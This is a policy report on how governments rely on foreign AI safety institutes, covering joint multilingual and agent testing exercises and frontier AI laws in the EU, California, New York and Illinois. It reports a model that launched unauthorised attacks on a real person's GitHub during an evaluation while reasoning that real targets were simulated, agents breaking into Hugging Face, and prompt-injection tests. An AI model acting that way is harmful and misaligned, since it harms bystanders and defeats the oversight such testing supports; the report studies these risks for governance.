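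Narayan also said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is good evidence that AISI was working on a current frontier model in October, but weaker evidence that the reversal had taken effect, because the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. In his reported remarks, Narayan did not say whether AISI had since received Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

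AISI and Anthropic were still working together on 23 October, when they published their findings on the July incident. Anthropic had replayed the evaluation from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on GitHub in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. AISI found that Mythos 5 often went ahead even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and that it frequently reasoned that real targets were simulated. Other governments can use findings like these to decide how far to trust AI agents, and AISI could contribute to them because it had the model.

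### An input that Britain does not control

AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July but could not get Mythos 5.1 in September. It had not become less competent, and no reported change in its powers, staff or funding explains the difference. The change came from a company in another country, probably under some influence from that country's government. In June the minister had told the Lords that AISI had early access because it was "very well respected by developers". Such respect evidently does not guarantee access if the developers' own government can step in.

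In principle, an institute that loses access can use its partner's results instead. Britain would then have moved from work sharing to reliance, and it was poorly placed to do so in September. The joint tests of 2024 had not required either institute to depend on the other's findings. CAISI was no longer publishing its safety reports, and there is no public evidence of whether it passed results to AISI in confidence. CAISI was also poorly equipped to test quickly for others. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI's director was hired and fired within days in April, and that his replacement resigned after a few months, leaving it without a permanent leader. If this small centre must finish its tests first, its partners may wait a long time for their turn.

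Some remedies that British politicians have proposed would not solve this problem. Several peers in the June debate wanted Britain to build its own frontier model, and one of them, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, predicted that America would restrict access again. Britain could use its own model if that happened, but AISI still would not know what the next American model can do. The minister preferred to build leverage by making parts of the AI supply chain that others cannot do without, with £1.1 billion for an AI hardware plan. That leverage could discourage Washington from excluding AISI, but it will take years to build. A law requiring developers to submit models before selling them in Britain would bind the companies, but they might then launch late in Britain or not at all, and an American export ban could still forbid them to comply.

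This affects other countries too. At the end of November, while setting out his plans for Britain's G20 presidency, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street. A small state that accepts gains access to some of the world's most experienced testers. But when AISI cannot get an American model, that state will not get AISI's findings on it either, and it has far less chance than Britain of persuading the White House to change its mind.

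## Do different institutes testing the same model get the same answer?

A government that relies on AISI's findings assumes that another competent tester would have found much the same. The American and British institutes ranked models differently in 2024, but they used different cyber tests. The Network's joint exercises show more directly how much testers differ on the same test.

### The Network and what its members want from it

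The Network has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that the new name reflects a renewed focus on the science of measurement and that Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same time.

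Britain and the United States describe their aims in the Network differently. Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke of building trust in AI and said Britain would "lead from the front". AISI's interim director promised to help partners develop rigorous and practical tests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for US interests.

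The contrast between the two statements is partly in tone, since Britain wants influence too. Both governments can agree on how to count a model's successes or report a margin of error without conceding much. It would be harder to agree on which abilities are dangerous enough to test. Neither statement proposes that members accept each other's reviews.

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this as a proof of concept. The institutes knew that the tests were probably too easy to show differences between the best models, but they wanted to learn about joint testing.

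All three ran GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to check whether the model makes up answers. The reading score is higher when the model gives more of the right answer and adds less to it.

| Institute | Maths score (%) | Reading score (%) | Prompts for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
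| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On the maths test, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, even though every problem has one right answer, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean examples were identical. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and traced the differences to two technical settings: the limit on how much the model could write, and the way the software picked the final answer out of the text. Either setting can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, for example if the model runs out of space before stating its answer.

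After the correction, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the United States' score, but Britain's was still 1.6 points below the American one. If the published margins are standard errors, as their size suggests, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. Britain may also have used different worked examples, which could explain some of the gap.

On the reading test, the institutes deliberately prompted the model differently to see how much it mattered. The American institute spent extra time refining its instructions, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British institute's, far more than chance could explain given the small margins of error. Both scores are legitimate, but the British one is closer to what someone gets by asking plainly, and the American one is closer to what the model can do for someone who works on the instructions. A ministry buying software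 may care more about the British score, and a cyber agency about the American one.

Singapore's maths score is the more troubling case for a government that relies on one foreign institute, because a score of 89.9% doesn't look wrong and Singapore found the problem by comparing its work with that of two other testers.

### When people and software grade the answers

Somebody has to judge whether a model's answer to a dangerous question is acceptable, whereas a maths answer is right or wrong. The Network's second exercise, published in February 2025, examined that judgement in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full report, covers two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but does not show which result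 belongs to which model.

The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. A third AI model graded the answers, and people at the institutes then regraded them in the languages they knew. Because Singapore produced most of the answers, this exercise is better evidence about graders and languages than about differences between testers.

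The automated grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. The rates for Farsi, French and Korean were between 6% and 9%, and those for the other four languages were 5% or below. The disagreements most often arose when the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, and the automated grader accepted the warning. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has since cited the Japanese and Telugu results.

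Japan's figures show how much automated grading can distort a result. Human graders found 81 of one model's 400 answers to a set of Japanese prompts unacceptable, and the automated grader caught only 41 of those. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It never flagged an answer that the human graders had accepted, so the Japanese team saw promise in it as a screening tool. But a government that read only the automated result for the first model would have thought about one answer in ten was unacceptable, when the human graders had found about one in five.

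Human graders disagreed as well. Asked how a rogue agent could disable copyright enforcement, one model gave similar answers in English and French, but only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the models wrote, so differences between graders could explain up to a fifth. Only one person graded the Telugu answers. The Japanese graders could see which model had written each answer and what the automated grader had decided, which may have biased them towards its verdicts.

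The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use did not work under Canadian law. Two countries can therefore grade the same answer differently without either making a mistake, and more careful testing won't remove that difference.

### What the average hides

On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Models generally did a little worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

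The gaps between languages were larger in some categories than in the overall averages. In French, both models scored within about one point of their English results overall, but 8 to 10 points lower on resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override the model's rules. The Japanese team found that such attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. But on privacy, both models scored lower in English than in their best other language, by about 8 points for one and about 14 for the other.

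Models also switched to English. In one Japanese test, 62% of the outputs from some models were in English, and one model answered more than three quarters of Telugu prompts in English. A Telugu score may therefore mostly measure the model's English. A state whose people speak a language outside the test has even less evidence to rely on, which is a good reason to run its own targeted test.

Britain ran a separate cyber test of Mistral Large in the same exercise, partly with prompts that Japan and South Korea had translated. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that settling the prompts beforehand made the review quicker than in the pilot. It also warns against treating any of the results as evidence that a model is safe to release.

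Not every participant had all the experts it needed in-house. Australia brought in researchers from its national science agency, a university and several specialist organisations, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Other small institutes could do the same.

### Agents are harder to grade

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States as a participant. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) that the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

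Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that no agent could do real damage. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes three kinds of task. Some asked outright for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. The rest were vague, or carried a risk the user had not noticed, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password.

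The larger model behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one in 23%. Two other models graded the agents' work and disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. In the second exercise, the highest disagreement rate for any language had been 18.9%. The models and tasks had changed, so the comparison is rough, but the reasons for the disagreements suggest that agents are harder to grade. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some automated graders passed it because the harm was not complete. The graders also had to decide whether certain tasks, such as sending someone's personal data to a doctor, were malicious.

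The Farsi results show how a government could mistake a model's incompetence for safety. On the tasks about sensitive information, the smaller model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. But the Canadian team found that the models often failed to operate the translated tools, so they could not finish harmful tasks they had started. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

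Even the shared English figures differ between chapters of the report. The larger model's English pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French chapter. The two teams may have treated unscorable tasks differently.

### Settings, bugs and a mistake in the summary

Britain led the cyber part of the third exercise. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, called Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking challenges. They first ran both with the same settings, allowing ten attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. Teams from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

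Most of the changes, such as removing one tool or adding instructions to reason step by step, had little clear effect on the success rate. The choice of test mattered far more. With the ordinary prompts, the models solved between 57% and 68% of the challenges in one set, Intercode, but only 8% to 11% in the other, Cybench, which uses professional-level tasks. Two institutes could therefore accurately report very different levels of hacking ability for the same model by using different tests.

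One model did respond to temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, and got worse as the testers raised it. But the report is inconsistent about which model this was: it is Model E in the detailed analysis, but Model F in the list of key findings and in AISI's own summary. An official who read only the summary would probably adjust the wrong model. The mistake is small, but a government relying on the review could catch it only by reading the full report.

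Faults in the test environment were more common. Automated searches found signs of them, such as missing files or unavailable services, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file that didn't exist. These faults probably made some scores too low, though a more capable model might have worked around them. Testers who all used the faulty task would share the error, so comparing their results wouldn't expose it.

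The institutes ran all three exercises in 2024 and 2025 on models that are now well behind the frontier, so the scores are a poor guide to the models governments face in late 2026. The sources of disagreement remain much more relevant, because testers still have to choose prompts, token limits and graders for new models.

### A worked example: 2 in 10 or 6 in 10?

Suppose two institutes each test the same model ten times on the same simulated break-in. The first has a small computing budget, so it stops each attempt after 1 million tokens and records 2 successes. The second allows 50 million tokens and records 6. The institutes have put different amounts of effort into elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do. A third government that can't run the test has to decide how to interpret the threefold difference.

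Some of the gap could be luck. If the extra budget made no difference and the model's true success rate were 40%, the average of the two results, two institutes making ten attempts each would differ by 1.7 successes on average, and by four or more about 11% of the time. Fisher's exact test, a standard method that doesn't require knowing the true rate, gives a 17% probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference. The results are compatible with a real difference of roughly zero to 67 percentage points.

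More attempts would show whether the difference is real. If each institute made 50 attempts and they recorded 10 and 30 successes, the rates would still be 20% and 60%, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. If everything except the budget was the same, the budget would then be the likely cause, and further attempts would not make the two scores agree. To make them agree, the institutes need a common protocol, or at least results at a budget they have both used.

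The institutes may not have to repeat the test to get those results. The second institute can count from its logs how many of its six successes took less than 1 million tokens. If the answer is two, the institutes agree about the model and differ only in how long they let it work. Seah and colleagues made this kind of calculation in the third exercise, using long runs to estimate what would have happened under tighter limits. The method takes almost no extra work, but the estimate could be off because an agent that knows it has less time might work differently.

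A common protocol can't use the same token budget indefinitely. In the July 2025 exercise, gains had flattened before 1 million tokens, and doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview was still improving when AISI stopped it at 100 million tokens. An institute that had kept the 2025 limit would have badly underestimated the model. Reporting the success rate at several budgets would stay useful longer than reporting a single score, and would let a relying government choose the budget that matches the attackers it worries about.

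### What the institutes have agreed so far

The San Diego meeting produced a first list of shared principles, which UK AISI published in February 2026 in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these principles, testers should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check their results for faults and report how uncertain those results are. They should also match the amount of elicitation to their purpose and consider different languages and cultures. Most of these principles address problems that the joint exercises had exposed.

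The members and the companies they met did not settle how much evaluators should share about their methods, or whether every test should be based on an explanation of how the measured ability could cause harm. A government relying on another country's test can't check a method it hasn't seen, and without that explanation it may not know what a score means for its own hospitals or power grid.

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul and completed their first best practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for testers outside the company that made the model, and covers tests that others have already written and that software grades. The guide builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, so CAISI's approach has shaped it even though Britain coordinates the Network.

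The guide follows the order of an evaluator's work. The evaluator first defines exactly what the test should measure, then checks that the questions suit that purpose and are neither too easy nor already in the model's training data. Next, the evaluator tries out prompts and settings, starts with small runs to catch faults, and keeps full logs of the final test. To stop evaluators from tuning their prompts to the questions they will report on, the Network recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using a handful for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score.

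The Network's guide distinguishes how testers grade answers from how they get the model to produce them, which is its most useful point for comparing institutes. It says that grading should always be comparable, with the same criteria and the same graders, because otherwise an apparent difference between two models may only reflect a difference in grading. If the aim is to see which model responds better to a particular prompt, everyone should use that prompt. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, testers may need different prompts for each, because a prompt that suits one model can hold another back.

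Both institutes in the example could have followed these rules. They both graded the model by whether it completed the break-in, and each could have a good reason for its budget. The guide leaves the token limit and number of attempts to evaluators, who should record their choices, including the model version, the company hosting it, the reasoning effort, the number of trials and whether safeguards were on. The third government would still receive two different scores, but it should be able to see why they differ.

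The guide also recommends that evaluators compare an automated grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. If they had done this for the Japanese answers, they would have seen that the software missed about half of the harmful ones and could have adjusted the result.

The same model can perform worse with one hosting company than with another, for example if the company has compressed it to save memory or configured it badly. This is a particular risk for institutes that run open models on their own machines. Two governments can confirm that they downloaded the same file and still test it under different conditions. The Network advises comparing a few early results with published scores and investigating any large discrepancy.

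### What the guide leaves out

The guide deliberately excludes agent tests, attacks on safeguards, assessments that need expert judges, human uplift studies, and tests of propensity (what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do). It also does not explain how to build a new test or interpret results. The Network says that many of the guide's recommendations also apply to agents, but refers readers elsewhere for the additional problems agents raise.

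These omissions cover most of the findings that would worry a foreign government in 2026. AISI's simulated attacks are agent tests, its work on jailbreaks tests safeguards, and the replays of the July incident measured propensity. Finding out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon requires human uplift studies or expert judges. For all of these, a government can't assume that two institutes followed the same agreed method, so it has to look at how each one did its testing.

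Leaving out interpretation is easier to defend, because each government has reason to decide for itself how much risk to accept. But interpretation also involves questions of fact, such as how well success against a simulated network predicts success against a real one, and the institutes could work on those together.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how individual members have taken up some of the open questions. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. That is sensible, but it means outsiders will be least able to check the most sensitive results. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start from the decision their work will inform, and to run light tests first to see whether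 deeper ones are worthwhile.

The Network plans to work on agents next. Until it does, the guide mainly supports relying on results from standard question sets. A relying state can check those results with little effort by running a public test on a model that the foreign institute has also tested. If the scores differ, the state and the institute can exchange logs, as the institutes did in 2024. If the scores match, the state has reason to trust the institute's basic testing, though not yet its judgement of an agent that can break into a computer network.

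## Are laws on frontier models converging, and do they accept each other's reviews?

The European Union and three American states now require the largest AI developers to publish how they handle extreme risks, to assess their models and to report serious incidents. The laws set very similar procedures but cover quite different models and harms. The similarity has not led regulators to accept each other's work. California and Illinois can let a developer follow certain federal rules in place of their own, but neither state's law allows this for foreign rules.

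### What the laws require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, all of which include the same four duties. A developer must write a safety framework, a document that sets out the severe risks it looks for and how it will respond to them. It must also publish at least a redacted version, assess its models for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks it finds.

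The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

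California passed the first American law on frontier models, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and WXXI News reported in October 2026 that it would take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

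The table compares what these laws require of the largest developers. The California entries come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the Illinois entries from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate first passed. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the same reporting deadlines and audit date for the signed law.

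| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or that the AI Office designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500m | Same test as California | Same test as California |
| Safety framework | Yes, under the Code | Yes; the developer must publish and follow it | Yes | Yes, from January 2028 |
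| Testing | Model evaluation and risk assessment | Developer's own risk assessment, with a published summary | Developer's own risk assessment | Developer's own risk assessment, with a published summary |
| Outside review | External evaluators under the Code, with two exceptions | Optional; the developer must disclose its use | Optional; the developer must disclose its use | Annual independent audit from January 2028 |
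| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m | $1m per violation | Similar enforcement to California's | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| In force | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties a year later |

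The New York entries and the details of the Code come mainly from CSIS. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes enforcement in the three states as nearly identical. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day reporting deadline, but the deadline is 72 hours in both the bill and the state senators' summary.

The gap between EU and California penalties grows with the size of the company. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual sales up to $600 million, while California could fine it $1 million per violation.

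### Which models and harms count

The computing thresholds count the floating-point operations, or individual calculations, used to train a model. The EU's strictest duties apply above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Using Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By that count, the EU's strictest duties would reach about eighteen models and the state laws only three. The true counts may be higher, because outside estimates will miss models whose developers reveal little about training.

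A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations must evaluate it and report incidents under EU law, but has no duties under the three state laws. The AI Office can also apply the EU duties to a smaller model if it believes the model poses a systemic risk. A draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose something similar to the legislature, but lawmakers dropped the provision.

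The laws also cover different harms. The American laws focus on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model carries out with little human control, and on models that escape control. The EU's Code adds risks to society such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. California and Illinois count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In the EU, one death or a serious cybersecurity breach makes an incident reportable.

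A year without incident reports in California could still include several attacks that a foreign cyber agency would want to know about. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If a similar break-in injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion, the developer would have to report it under California's definitions only if the model had also deceived the developer to get round its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Even then, the law exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it. The EU's Code, by contrast, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

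Britain has no comparable law and leaves AI risks to its existing regulators. CSIS's comparison does not cover South Korea's AI Basic Act, Japan's law to promote AI, or any law from China or Vietnam, so the evidence for convergence on frontier models is mostly American and European. CSIS also notes that voices from the Global South were "conspicuously absent" from the process that produced these rules.

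### Why do the laws look alike?

Anu Bradford, a law professor, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. A company that must meet a strict rule to sell in the EU may find it cheaper to follow it everywhere, and other governments can then adopt the rule at little cost to the company. If this effect explained the American laws, they should share distinctive features of the EU's.

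Laws on frontier models mostly don't accept each other's reviews, and they differ in scope. The US state laws leave out the risks to society that the EU covers and use a higher computing threshold, which CSIS traces to President Biden's 2023 executive order. EU negotiators used the same order as a benchmark when writing their own rules for frontier models, so US policy had some influence on the EU's. California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further than the EU's rules. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on the companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

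The Brussels effect could still shape what companies do, even if it did not shape what American legislators wrote. Detecting it would require comparing how a developer behaves where EU rules apply and where they do not. For example, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. If it still hired the external evaluators that the Code calls for, that would suggest that it follows the Code everywhere, while skipping them would suggest that it follows the Code only where it applies. There is no public evidence of whether it hired them.

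A similar effect may operate inside the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have set a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states and everywhere else. This is a law firm's prediction, made before two of the three laws had taken effect.

The texts of the California and Illinois laws are strong evidence that lawmakers copied each other. The California Legislature listed ten topics that a developer's safety framework must cover. The Illinois General Assembly listed the same ten in the same order, with identical wording apart from a cross-reference. Both laws also require a developer to publish a report on its website that identifies that website, a redundancy that two legislatures are very unlikely to have written independently.

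When Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act originally covered models based on their training cost, with a separate test for cheaper models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. The final version replaced both tests with California's combination of computing power and revenue.

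The state laws resemble each other because of copying, but California's own rules appear to come partly from what developers were already doing. The California Legislature declared that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of writing and publishing safety frameworks, but that some reported too little or inconsistently. Twenty leading companies had signed commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law. The law also lets developers include the required information in a system card, a document that many already publish with a new model.

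CSIS shows that many provisions that would have required companies to do something new struggled to pass, as we would expect if lawmakers were writing down existing practice. California and New York both considered compulsory outside evaluation but removed it before their bills became law. None of the newer state bills revived the shutdown requirement. Illinois, the main exception, kept compulsory audits, but by June 2026 OpenAI was also proposing annual audits, so resistance to them had weakened.

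SB 53 is based on existing practice, but it lets California fine a company that ignores its own framework. Previously, the company risked only its reputation. The company still writes the framework and may weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

CSIS prefers to call the process "coevolution", in which the same people and companies influenced several sets of rules at once. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing the bill. Civil-society groups, Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI also took part on both sides of the Atlantic.

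"Coevolution" describes the convergence well but obscures its separate causes. Copying explains most of the similarity between the states' laws, while earlier company practice best explains what those laws share with the EU's. The Brussels effect has the least evidence so far. That could change now that the EU can impose fines, which give companies more reason to change their practices worldwide.

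A government deciding whether to defer to another's reviews should consider why their laws are similar. The legislatures consulted many of the same people and started from what the same companies were already doing, so their agreement is little evidence that the checks they require are sufficient. It would be better evidence if they had reached it independently. There is also reason to doubt that the companies' existing practices are sufficient. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

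### California accepts federal rules, under conditions

SB 53 defers to federal standards in a limited way. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting critical safety incidents if its standard is about as strict as California's or stricter, and its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal standard doesn't need to require a report to California.

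Once the office has designated a federal standard, a developer can declare that it will follow that standard instead of California's reporting rules. California then treats the developer as complying with those rules as long as it meets the federal standard. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California's law, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine. The office must withdraw the designation if the standard no longer qualifies.

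This is close to what the WHO calls recognition, since California would accept another authority's rule without requiring separate compliance with its own. California would not have to accept that authority's opinion of a particular company, and it would keep its power to punish. The arrangement covers only incidents, so a developer would still have to publish its framework and risk assessments under Californian law.

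The "Interoperability" section of the Illinois General Assembly bill goes further. A developer that follows a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole Act, not just the part on incidents. The conditions are also stricter. The federal standard must deal with catastrophic risk about as well as the Illinois law does and require independent audits that are at least about as demanding. The bill requires the state agency to designate standards, whereas California only permits it. But CSIS found no federal framework for frontier AI in force in June 2026, so the agency had no obvious standard to designate.

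Neither clause covers foreign rules. A legislature could easily add them, but the requirement that the foreign rule be equivalent would be harder to meet. The EU's Code allows ten days to report a death, while California allows 24 hours to tell an authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death. But the Code allows only two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, where California's ordinary deadline is 15 days. Because neither set of deadlines is stricter for every kind of incident, each regulator could reject the other's reports as inadequate. They would have to agree on common deadlines or accept each other's reports only for some kinds of incident.

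### What foreign governments can learn from the state laws

Foreign governments also have no right to see the incident reports. California law lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and exempts them from public-records requests. Illinois's bill includes nearly the same list of recipients and a similar exemption. California will publish annual summaries from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2029, both containing only anonymised totals. A small country that wants to know whether a particular model was involved in an incident will have to ask the US federal government or the developer.

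A foreign government can learn more from what developers must publish. Before or when they release a new frontier model, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how far third-party evaluators took part. But developers write these summaries themselves, and may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or American national security. They are likely to be allowed to remove findings about weapons or software flaws, which are the kind other governments would most like to see.

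From 2028, Illinois's audits should provide a partial check. The auditor will have access to the unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill doesn't require the auditor to be American, so one firm could in principle conduct audits for several governments. But the audit covers only whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, and doesn't include an independent test of the model, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

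California and Illinois both define deployment in a way that makes it easier for foreign institutes to test models. Neither state's law counts giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as deployment, so a developer can let AISI test an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report.

### The EU's clauses on outside reviewers

Article 39 of the AI Act covers conformity assessment bodies outside the EU, which check products against the Act's requirements. It probably has little to do with frontier models. In other industries such bodies usually certify that a product meets the rules, but none of the duties that CSIS lists for general-purpose models involves obtaining a certificate, so the EU would have no foreign certificates to recognise.

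The Code of Practice gives outsiders a larger role by committing companies to use external evaluators. CSIS describes two exceptions, one for companies that can't find adequate experts and one for new models that are similar enough to a model that already counts as safe. The second exception raises the problem that WHO calls "sameness of product", as the two versions of Mythos Preview did. A company that wants to avoid the cost of outside evaluation has an incentive to judge its models similar, so the AI Office would need to check the comparison.

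The exceptions were a compromise. According to CSIS, AI companies complained that external evaluation went beyond what the AI Act required, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The external evaluator gives the AI Office evidence but does not decide whether the company has complied.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself and can draw on outside experts. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes this as a further step for cases where a company's information is insufficient. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and that Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford is its Lead Scientific Adviser. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who helped to lead the survey of 24 countries, chairs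 the panel. British expertise can therefore inform the EU's reviews, but the AI Office would be commissioning or conducting those reviews itself rather than relying on AISI's findings.

### What a federal law might change

The Trump administration has had a task force to challenge state AI laws in court since December 2025, and in March 2026 it asked Congress to replace many of them with a light national framework. If Congress did so, California's and Illinois's provisions could lose effect, along with their mechanisms for accepting federal standards. Several proposals would replace these provisions with more regulation than the administration asked for.

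OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress build on the three state laws and then override them. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Large developers would also undergo annual audits, under common standards meant to make the audits "interoperable" across jurisdictions. The blueprint doesn't specify whether this includes foreign jurisdictions. If it does, a government could use an audit from another country as evidence, though it might still judge the results for itself.

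OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, would also let developers share models with testing partners "before or alongside CAISI review". A statute with that wording would have given AISI's access some protection against the White House's request in September. It would offer less protection against an export ban under separate legal powers.

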